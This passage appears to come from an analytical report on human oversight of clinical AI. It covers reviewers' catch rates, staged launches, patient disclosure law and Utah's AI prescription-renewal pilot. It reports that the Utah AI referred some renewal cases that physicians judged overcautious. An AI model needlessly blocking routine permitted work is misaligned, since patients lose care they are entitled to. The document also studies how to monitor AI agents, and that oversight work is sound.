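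Some newer sepsis tools have better published results. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI governance in academic hospitals, gives Cleveland Clinic's 2025 figures for a sepsis platform used in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The platform found 46% more cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. The improvement is large, but the hospital reported these figures itself, and they don't include how many cases the platform missed. If the older tools had caught 33% of cases, as Epic's did in Michigan, the new one would catch 48% and still miss about half.

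### Twelve studies that reported no oversight

Michigan's check came from researchers, and it is unclear how often hospitals check their own tools. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

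Yesil doesn't name the review or explain how its researchers chose the studies, so this is weak evidence. The article's headline is also stronger than the finding justifies, because a hospital may have oversight that a paper about the tool's accuracy never mentions. If half of all hospitals had formal oversight after launch, and one in ten papers from those hospitals described it, each paper would have a 5% chance of reporting oversight, and there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 did. Even if the 12 papers were a random sample and each fully described its hospital's arrangements, finding no oversight in any of them would be compatible with about one in four hospitals having it.

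*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a counterexample, an agent inside an electronic record system whose operators combine live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring. But the paper calls such arrangements rare in practice. It cites a trial of ambient scribes that covered 8,527 consultations and measured documentation time and burnout, but not the accuracy of the notes.

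Other evidence suggests that the gap is common. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of surveyed hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* describes how researchers retrospectively scored two AI deployments in England's NHS against a readiness checklist. At launch, work on procurement and data protection was more complete than work on local validation, monitoring and stop rules (conditions, written down before launch, that oblige a hospital to pause or withdraw a tool). Two deployments can't represent the whole NHS, and the researchers didn't formally test whether different people would score the checklist the same way.

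Monitoring gets harder when clinicians can build their own tools. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform that lets clinicians write reusable tasks for a language model, such as drafting a discharge summary. They had run 752 tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two tasks had gone through central review for use across the organisation. At about 20 runs per task, a 5% error rate would produce about one error in a typical task, far too few to measure the share of errors that review catches. The paper recommends logging everything and reviewing tasks in proportion to how widely people use them, which seems sensible as long as a rarely used task can't do serious harm.

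### When an agent takes several steps

An agent is an AI system that makes a series of decisions, such as choosing a test, reading the result and proposing a treatment. Suppose an agent is managing a patient with chest pain. On the first day, it omits a clot-preventing drug. It orders the right tests on the second day and reaches the correct diagnosis on the third. A reviewer who checks only the diagnosis will miss the omitted drug and approve the agent's work.

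Chen and colleagues tested how often this happens by replaying 300 cases in stages. At each stage, the AI received only the evidence available by then and had to decide on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. Another model rated each decision for potential harm, and clinicians rated a sample, which the researchers used to correct the overall rates. The seven systems included GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, and some much smaller ones.

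The main set came from 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. The figure was 76.2% for heart patients at an American hospital and 39.6% for a set of written cases, though researchers tested only four of the systems on those. In most of the failures, the AI left out an urgent action or reached a conclusion too early.

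These ratings describe what could have happened if someone had followed the AI's advice; no patient was harmed. The model and the clinicians disagreed more about potential harm than about anything else they rated. Longer runs also offer more opportunities for error. The hospital cases averaged nearly five stages, including the final diagnosis. If each of four earlier decisions had an independent 18% chance of being unsafe (an invented figure), 55% of runs would contain at least one unsafe decision, even though the agent might look acceptable at each step.

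Catching an agent's error doesn't necessarily fix it, because the agent keeps acting afterwards. For 150 first errors, Chen and colleagues compared a bare instruction to reconsider with a correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

| | Told only to reconsider | Given an explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New potentially unsafe decision soon afterwards | 19.7% | 30.2% |
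| Defensible recovery | 15.0% | 56.0% |

If these rates applied to the 30 errors that reviewer A caught, a plain "reject" button would fix about 7 of them and an explained correction about 22. The explained correction is clearly better overall, but the reviewer has to keep watching afterward, because new potentially unsafe decisions followed in nearly a third of cases. A hospital should record whether the reviewer noticed the error and whether the agent's next few decisions were safe.

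Measuring whether the review works requires a record of each step. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that stores the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, and limits the agent to a predefined list of actions. Reviewers can then go through a missed diagnosis step by step, as doctors do when they discuss cases that went badly at a morbidity and mortality conference. They can also remove a test result from the chart and run the case again to see whether the agent was relying on it. So far it has been tested only on past cases, so nobody knows how much time these reviews would take or whether they would change clinicians' decisions.

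Auditing whole runs will take longer than checking final answers. At two minutes a step, 100 runs of five steps take nearly 17 hours, compared with just over three hours for the final answers alone. The 25 German doctors and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) expected agents to take over routine administration but to add monitoring, checking and the handling of exceptions. The arithmetic supports these expectations, but the interviews didn't measure the workload. A hospital that can't audit every run should read a random sample in full, since reading only the last step of every run would miss most of what Chen and colleagues found.

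If an agent acts before anyone reviews its work, the hospital also has to sample the cases the agent handled alone and count those it should have referred to a person. How long it takes to find an error also matters. If an agent wrongly stops a patient's blood thinner and a reviewer notices three weeks later, the hospital shouldn't count the error as caught.

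## Telling patients about AI and its review

A hospital that has measured what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch knows how well the review protects patients, but the patients usually don't. Most hear only a sentence such as "a doctor checks every result", without the facts they need to judge how much it should reassure them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a patient's willingness to rely on a hospital, and trustworthiness is whether the hospital deserves it. Patients can also trust a tool that isn't trustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a study in which 83% of patients considered AI-written summaries of pathology reports beneficial. Pathologists found omissions in 36% of their evaluations of the summaries and potentially misleading content in 26%. The patients liked the summaries partly because they could not tell what was missing.

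A promise of human review is a factual claim, and it can mislead patients even when it is true. A hospital that employed the invented reviewer B could truthfully say that "a doctor checks every result". But most patients would take this to mean that the doctor would probably notice a mistake, and reviewer B missed four out of five mistakes. The claim can also be false. If a clinic reads a random 5% of its AI's messages and tells everyone that "our clinicians review AI messages", it misleads 19 patients in 20.

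### What patients say they want

The promise of a doctor's review matters because many patients accept AI only on that condition. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, in which 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Nearly half of adults therefore seem to accept AI only if a doctor oversees it. If a hospital's doctors can't override the AI in practice, these people haven't really agreed to its use.

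Among respondents, 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing X-rays and other images if a doctor could override it, and 52% were comfortable with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI. Patients apparently care more that a doctor is involved than whether the doctor or the AI leads, although the order does affect whom the public blames when a patient is harmed.

The survey of 1,007 clinicians found that 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with the arrangement. HealthDay's headline is misleading because the survey didn't compare clinicians' own comfort with patients'. The "20-percentage-point gap" comes from subtracting a share of doctors from a share of patients. It is fair to conclude that many doctors underestimate how open their patients are.

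Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found less comfort with AI than Gallup did. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since Gallup's question mentioned that the doctor could override the AI. When Pew asked about diagnosis with a final human review, 47% were open to it, and another 3% would let AI diagnose alone.

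Pew also asked when people want to know about AI and published the answers in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). The table combines both sets of results for the tasks they share.

| Task | Open to AI alone | Open if a human does a final review | Not open | Want to be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% | 56% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% | 64% |
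| Taking notes in an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% | 72% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% | 80% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% | 81% |

People can want to know about AI without objecting to it. Two-thirds of adults are open to AI analysing scans in some form and 81% want to be told, so at least 47% hold both views.

Patients agree even more strongly about oversight during an examination. In an intercontinental survey by Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026), *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. But the endoscopist is already performing the examination, so patients give up nothing to keep that oversight. The survey result doesn't measure how many would wait three months longer for a scan so that a second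 doctor could read it.

Interviews better explain the reasons for patients' answers. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the findings of 25 qualitative studies, with 528 participants in total. Patients worried about data leaks, unreliable or opaque diagnoses, less time with their doctor, unclear responsibility, unequal access and the replacement of staff. Hou and colleagues conclude that many of these concerns rest on facts rather than misunderstandings. If so, a leaflet won't remove them, and a hospital that wants patients to worry less about data leaks has to secure the data. Most of the studies came from richer regions, and the oldest date from 2019, when patients were discussing very different software.

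It is unclear whether patients are becoming more accepting of AI in their care. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, writes that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment. But SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*, which reports a poll of 1,007 adults, found that the share open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. Pew found little overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve patients' health, but among adults under 30 the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. A hospital with many young patients shouldn't assume that they will become more comfortable with AI as they get used to it.

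What people say in a survey can also be a poor guide to what they do. Healthcare Dive describes a 2019 experiment in which Boston University researchers offered students a health assessment. Of those who expected a doctor, 40% took it up, compared with 26% of those who expected a computer. The experiment is old and no doctor oversaw the computer, but it measured an actual choice. People can also be more willing to use AI than their survey answers suggest. According to the title of an SSRS release, half of Americans who use AI rely on it for important health decisions, presumably usually without a clinician checking. A hospital will learn more from counting the patients who decline a tool, ask about it or stay away than from another survey.

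### What happens when patients are told

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,455 people rated replies to patients' messages. Respondents rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. But when the researchers disclosed an AI author, satisfaction was lower than with a human author. More than 75% were satisfied whoever the author was.

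People liked the AI's text but were less satisfied when it was labeled as AI-written. Leaving off the label to keep patients more satisfied would be a bad policy, because the extra satisfaction would depend on a false belief. It would also be risky, as patients may find out later. The loss in satisfaction from telling them seems tolerable if most remain satisfied.

The labels in the experiment don't quite match hospital practice either, because in hospitals AI writes a draft and a clinician is supposed to check it. Respondents also had no history with the doctor who supposedly sent the reply, so the study can't show whether a patient who learns about the AI thinks less of the doctor. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, researchers have rarely examined how AI affects patients' trust or shared decisions. In Pew's survey, 47% expected AI to make the relationship between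 patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to make the relationship better, but these are only predictions. A patient might take the disclosure as a sign that the doctor is too busy to write, or might respect the doctor for being open.

A hospital could test how the wording of a notice affects patients' satisfaction by randomising them to one of two accurate notices, such as "AI helped to write this message" and "Dr Lee checked and edited this message, which AI drafted", and asking them afterwards about the reply and the doctor. To detect a fall in satisfaction from 75% to 70%, it would need about 1,250 answers for each notice. It could use the second notice only on messages that Dr Lee had checked and edited.

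### When to disclose

One strong argument for **disclosing every use** is that patients can't find out for themselves. In Pew's survey, 16% said that a care provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. If the hospital decides which uses are worth mentioning, it can leave out the embarrassing ones. Uses that seem minor can also matter, as when an AI scribe records the wrong drug dose and the error ends up in a prescription. In a survey of 3,000 US adults in November 2025, University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* found that only 14% to 16% of respondents required neither notification nor permission.

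Others would disclose AI only when it influences a clinical decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends disclosure where AI "materially influences diagnosis, surveillance or treatment". The best reason for this limit is that a notice should help the patient decide something. A patient facing a biopsy can ask whether a doctor agreed with the AI, but has no use for a notice that software formatted a letter. Patients who receive ten notices per visit will probably stop reading them, including the one about the biopsy. The weakness of this standard is that "materially" is unclear, and may or may not cover the referral-sorting software that Liu and Liu discuss.

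Matt Hollingsworth, who runs Carta Healthcare, which sells administrative software, argues against disclosing background tools. In Fierce Healthcare's *Most Americans don't trust AI in healthcare settings, feel transparency would help*, he says that scanners have contained AI for years and that patients don't ask how a PET scan works. He worries that frightened patients who learn how common AI is may avoid care altogether. Carta has an obvious interest in this view, and about two-thirds of the people in its own survey said that an explanation would make them more comfortable. But avoiding care would be harmful. If a notice put off 1% of 10,000 women due for breast screening, 100 would stay at home. At the MASAI trial's detection rate of about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that group would probably include at most one woman with a detectable cancer. That number is small, but missing her cancer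 could be fatal. The clinic can check whether the notice reduces attendance by comparing figures from before and after it was introduced.

These positions conflict less if the hospital uses more than one kind of notice. It can publish a list of every AI tool it runs, including the ones inside scanners, and notify patients individually about tools that influence their care, record what they say, or write to them about their health. This addresses the worry about hidden uses without filling each visit with warnings, but only if someone keeps the list up to date.

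### What the law requires

California and Texas treat human review in opposite ways. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when generative AI produced a message about a patient's health, and to explain in the message how to reach a person. The law doesn't cover administrative messages such as appointment reminders, and it exempts any message that a licensed or certified care provider has read and reviewed.

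The exemption makes sense if the clinician has adopted the message as their own, and it gives clinics a reason to have someone read the message. But it requires only that a clinician review the message. Physicians in the simulation sent faulty drafts unedited. If a physician in California read such a draft and still sent it unedited, the patient could receive the same errors without any mention of AI. A clinic that expects disclosure to lower satisfaction also has a motive to claim the exemption after a cursory review.

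Texas has no equivalent exemption. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they use it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires care providers to disclose AI used in a service or treatment by the day they first provide it or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. A doctor who corrects an AI-drafted message about a test result needn't mention the AI in California, but probably must in Texas. A hospital with clinics in both states would find it simpler to disclose in both.

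European law has a problem similar to California's. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" and supports a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that a clinician usually makes the formal decision, so most clinical AI falls outside Article 22. The human review meant to protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

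A token review might not defeat the claim. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue the same about a risk score that doctors nearly always follow, though a court might treat medicine differently from lending.

Ankolekar also cites the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. But Article 86, as adopted in 2024, limits this right to systems listed in Annex III, such as those that triage emergency patients. The right may not cover a patient whose scan was processed by software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. European hospitals would do better to offer an explanation in every case, even when the Act does not require one.

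### An explanation patients can use

In Ankolekar's example, AI gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer, and the patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer. The radiologist has the score and a heatmap but can't explain why. More technical detail probably wouldn't help, because it can overload patients and lead them to defer to the doctor.

Ankolekar proposes telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its relevant limits, and the alternatives. For the nodule, the useful fact is how many of 100 earlier patients with a similar score turned out to have cancer. If the hospital has never checked this, it shouldn't present the 87% as the patient's risk.

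Some patients may care less about explanations than lawyers do. Liu and Liu cite two British citizens' juries that preferred accuracy to explainability in the healthcare scenarios they considered. Each jury had 18 members and deliberated for five days. Thirty-six people can't represent every patient, but their view is a reason not to replace a good tool with a worse one merely because it is easier to explain.

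### Refusing, contesting and correcting

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, writes that a right to refuse means something only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. If the only way to avoid the AI is to wait three more months for a scan, few ill people can afford to refuse. The hospital therefore has to plan the alternative before it prints the notice, and the work involved varies a lot between tools:

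| Use | How to tell patients | What happens if a patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Public list of tools | Staff call or send a standard letter |
| Ambient scribe | Ask before recording starts | The clinician writes the note, and the visit may take longer |
| Sepsis alert | Admission leaflet and public list | Usually no separate pathway; ordinary checks continue for everyone |
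| Cancer screening read | Notice with the invitation | Two radiologists read the scan without AI |

Letting patients decline AI need not add much work. If a clinic screened 10,000 women a year for breast cancer using the MASAI trial's arrangement and 5% declined AI, it would need about 440 extra readings, because most of those 500 scans would otherwise have had one reader. The clinic should also tell women that declining AI may make a cancer less likely to be found, since AI-supported screening found more cancers in the trial.

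Patients can't sensibly opt out of some tools. Liu and Liu note that a patient may decline a tool in the consulting room and still be in a referral queue that AI manages. Removing one person from the queue's software would leave everyone else's order unchanged and might leave that person with no place at all. For such tools, Liu and Liu want patients' representatives to influence the rules before the hospital sets them, and individual patients to be able to challenge particular decisions. The hospital should say openly that patients can't refuse these tools.

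Hospitals need separate rules for emergencies and for patients who lack capacity. Staff shouldn't delay treatment for a patient with suspected sepsis to discuss software, but they can tell the patient or family afterwards. Yu also mentions teenagers who are happy with AI while their parents object. Hospitals can decide in advance who settles these disagreements, probably by following their ordinary consent rules.

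A patient who agreed to the use of AI may still dispute its result, and needs a person to reconsider it. That person shouldn't be the one who approved the output, and should look at the original scan or record before seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. They also need the authority to change the result and a deadline for replying. If 1% of 10,000 patients a year asked for this and each request took 15 minutes, the hospital would need 25 hours of a specialist's time a year. Most hospitals could spare that time, but they have to put it on someone's rota.

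If an AI scribe wrote that a patient takes warfarin when she doesn't, someone has to fix the note, find the letters and prescriptions that repeat the mistake, and tell the people who received them. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Americans can ask for an amendment under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, though the care provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The hospital should also add each confirmed mistake to its count of AI errors, because the patient caught something the reviewer missed.

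### A notice for one scan

This sample notice is for a chest CT scan where the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The figures are invented.

> **How we use AI to read your chest scan**
>
> A radiologist will read your scan and record what they see, then look at the result of an AI program that marks possible growths in the lungs. The radiologist decides what goes in your report and can reject the program's result. The program makes mistakes. In our last check, it missed 20 of 250 growths that needed follow-up. Our radiologists found 14 of those and missed the other 6. We have not yet checked how well the program works for people under 40. You can ask for a radiologist to read your scan without the program, and you will not wait longer for your result. If you think your result is wrong, you can call the number below. Another radiologist will read your scan and write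 to you within five working days.

The hospital has to be able to prove what each paragraph says. If radiologists on the night shift see the AI's marks as soon as the image opens, the first paragraph is false, and the hospital has to change either how the night shift works or the notice. In the second paragraph, the six growths missed by both the program and the radiologists are only the ones that someone has found since. The radiologists' catch rate is based on only 20 growths that the program missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly 90%. The figures also no longer apply once the developer updates the program.

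Ankolekar suggests judging an explanation by whether patients can use it, and cites estimates that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with the health information they need. Before using the notice, the hospital could give it to 20 patients and ask them who decides what goes in the report, how to refuse the program and what to do about a result they doubt. If eight think the computer decides, the hospital should rewrite the first paragraph and test the notice again with 20 different patients.

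## Launching in stages, pausing and stopping

The error figures in a patient notice have to come from the hospital's own patients, and a hospital has no such figures on the day it installs a tool. Launching in stages lets the hospital collect them while a mistake can affect only a few people. Each stage should last only long enough to answer the question it was designed for, because delay also harms patients.

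### Four stages

| Stage | Evidence that permits the next stage | Who decides to move on | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | An error rate below a limit set beforehand, including in high-risk groups | The clinical lead and whoever checked the outputs | Either of them |
| Small pilot: a few clinicians use the tool and review every output | An acceptable catch rate on planted errors, enough time for each review, and no unexplained serious harm | A safety committee | Any clinician in the pilot |
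| Wider use: every site uses the tool, still with full review | Error and catch rates that hold for several months at new sites and in each patient group | The safety committee, with a patient representative | Any clinician for one patient, the shift supervisor for a site |
| Reduced review: a sample, plus referred cases | No next stage; the committee renews permission every few months | The safety committee | The clinician on call, or the software when it reaches a preset limit |

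A silent trial doesn't have to lead to a launch. Poursoltan and colleagues list other possible decisions, such as recalibrating the model, changing its alert threshold, using it for different patients or delaying its use. They also warn that the stages don't necessarily form a sequence and that more automation isn't always better. For many tools, full review may be the right permanent arrangement, so a hospital can reasonably stay at the third stage.

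An AI tool that will work under reduced review has to recognise the cases it should refer to a person. The best time to test this is during full review, when someone reads every case and can count the ones the tool should have referred but didn't. Once people read only a sample, they miss most of those cases.

The committee shouldn't include anyone whose budget or bonus depends on the launch. Stopping the tool should be easier than starting it. A nurse who sees two strange outputs in an hour should be able to pause it without asking permission, but only the committee should be able to restart it. If the hospital has kept its old way of working, an unnecessary pause will usually mean only a day of slower work.

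### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has published an unusually full record of a staged launch. A 2024 law lets state officials set aside specific rules for one company for a limited time, to learn whether the rules need changing. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement under this law with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. Both sides signed the published text, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

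Under the agreement, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The AI compares the prescription with records of dispensed medicines in the Surescripts network. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

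The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office wrote that the list also excluded injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion was not strict, because the list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same memo proposed requiring recent blood tests for patients on these drugs.

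In the agreement's first phase, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. In the second, they would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy received them. In the third, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now has to reach 250 renewals separately, and moving to the second phase still requires the office's approval.

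The change is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets reveal little about blood thinners. Even within a class, one common drug can account for most of the renewals. The original list put aspirin in the same class as apixaban, so that class could reach 250 renewals with very few for apixaban.

The three phases don't include a silent trial. Doctronic's application relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where its top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from noticing that a long-term drug no longer suits someone. Doctronic could have run its system silently on renewal requests that physicians were already handling, and learned more about the task before any patient depended on the system.

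### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged the referral appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in the rest.

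At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The physician would have agreed with about 655 of them and wanted more information on about 65. Without the review, those 65 renewals would have gone to a pharmacy, though they would not necessarily all have caused injuries. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

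A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This is a more lenient measure than the 91%. If the second physician saw only the disputed cases, the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In a fairer test, the second physician would also have rechecked a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that the physicians reported the data themselves.

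Utah told its medical board in its *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the 9% is less worrying, since some disagreement is normal. But the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The results are fairly good evidence that the AI draws similar conclusions to a physician from the same notes, but they can't show that the notes were complete.

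Three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, with a physician authorising every renewal, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen without a physician. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

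### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without such a decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

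The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to review the data with them, and complained that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

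The state's reply is a good argument against suspending the first phase. If a physician was reading every request properly, stopping the AI would have protected few patients. But the board objected mainly to renewals without a clinical decision, which the later phases would allow, and a promise of full review now doesn't address that. The evidence better supports the position of Jan Carney, president of the American College of Physicians, and Mary Tipton of its Utah chapter, who urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe and effective.

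The board was also right about the process. The state has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, a company with a newer pilot, had to meet with the board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. *HealthDay* describes Nolla as the first company to do so.

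### Accountability and widening scope

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a developer significantly changes a tool that people have already accepted, without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

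The state's review supported her first concern. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would almost always have been $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

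The physician named on the AI's prescription renewals has less professional responsibility than a pharmacist or patient would probably assume. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal, so an accountable practitioner stands behind it. An injured patient can still sue, but under the signed agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided that the physician has no direct contact with the patient or other care providers.

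The state has narrowed Doctronic's pilot by removing two drugs from its list, butalbital (a barbiturate in some headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats). But the wider program has grown. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI for renewing prescriptions, one from Expect Fitness for pelvic-floor therapy, and one from Nolla that lets an AI start treatment for mild to moderate acne. The state has also agreed to test further tools with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health.

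Each new pilot has its own agreement, so this isn't quite what Mello warned about. Acne creams are also a sensible place to try new prescriptions, since a bad reaction usually means redness or peeling. But starting a treatment, unlike renewing one, requires a diagnosis, so good results from renewals are weak evidence that new prescriptions will go well. The state lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, so it will at least hear this argument.

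As of late November 2026, the office still listed Doctronic among its pilots. It gave the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said that any continuation would need a decision, but didn't say whether it had made one. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

### What 250 reviews can prove

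Suppose, as a hypothetical result and not Utah's, that physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful errors. It would be tempting to conclude that the AI doesn't make them. To see how high the true rate could still be, let p be the chance that a renewal contains a harmful error. If reviewers recognise every such error, the chance of finding none in 250 is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

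(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2%.

Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives a quick approximation, and 3 ÷ 250 is also 1.2%. If the true error rate were higher than that, reviewers would probably have found at least one error in 250 reviews.

Reviewers don't catch every error, however. If they catch 60% of errors, they find them at a rate of only 0.6 × p. The same 250 clean reviews then put an upper limit of 1.2% on 0.6 × p, and so about 2% on p. The table applies this calculation to 10,000 later renewals that nobody checks beforehand. Its last row uses the catch rate from the simulation in which physicians caught about a third of faulty message drafts.

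| Catch rate | Upper bound after 250 clean reviews | Harmful errors that 10,000 renewals could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | up to about 120 |
| 60% | 2.0% | up to about 200 |
| 33% | 3.6% | up to about 360 |

These are rates that 250 clean reviews can't rule out, but the real number could be far lower, or even zero. If an AI made a harmful error in one renewal in 500, then even with reviewers who caught every error, about 61% of the time 250 reviews would turn up no harmful errors. The AI would then make about 20 in the next 10,000 renewals.

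To bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000, a care provider would need about 3,000 clean reviews if its reviewers caught every error, or 5,000 if they caught 60%. Utah's second phase would help, because 1,250 clean reviews give an upper bound of about 0.24%, or 0.4% with the lower catch rate. Its new rule of 250 per group could also produce more reviews. If the groups match the nine classes on the original list, full review would cover 2,250 renewals. The average across all groups would then be fairly well known, but the upper bound for blood thinners alone would still be 1.2% at best.

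The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250. The state concedes in its memo that the people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients in ways nobody has measured. Early users may be younger or more comfortable with technology, and may take fewer drugs. If Doctronic changes the model after the 250th review, the count should start again.

The 250 reviews would still almost certainly expose a tool that harms one patient in 20, which is a reasonable aim for a first phase. But they aren't enough to justify issuing blood thinners without prior review.

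### Three stop rules

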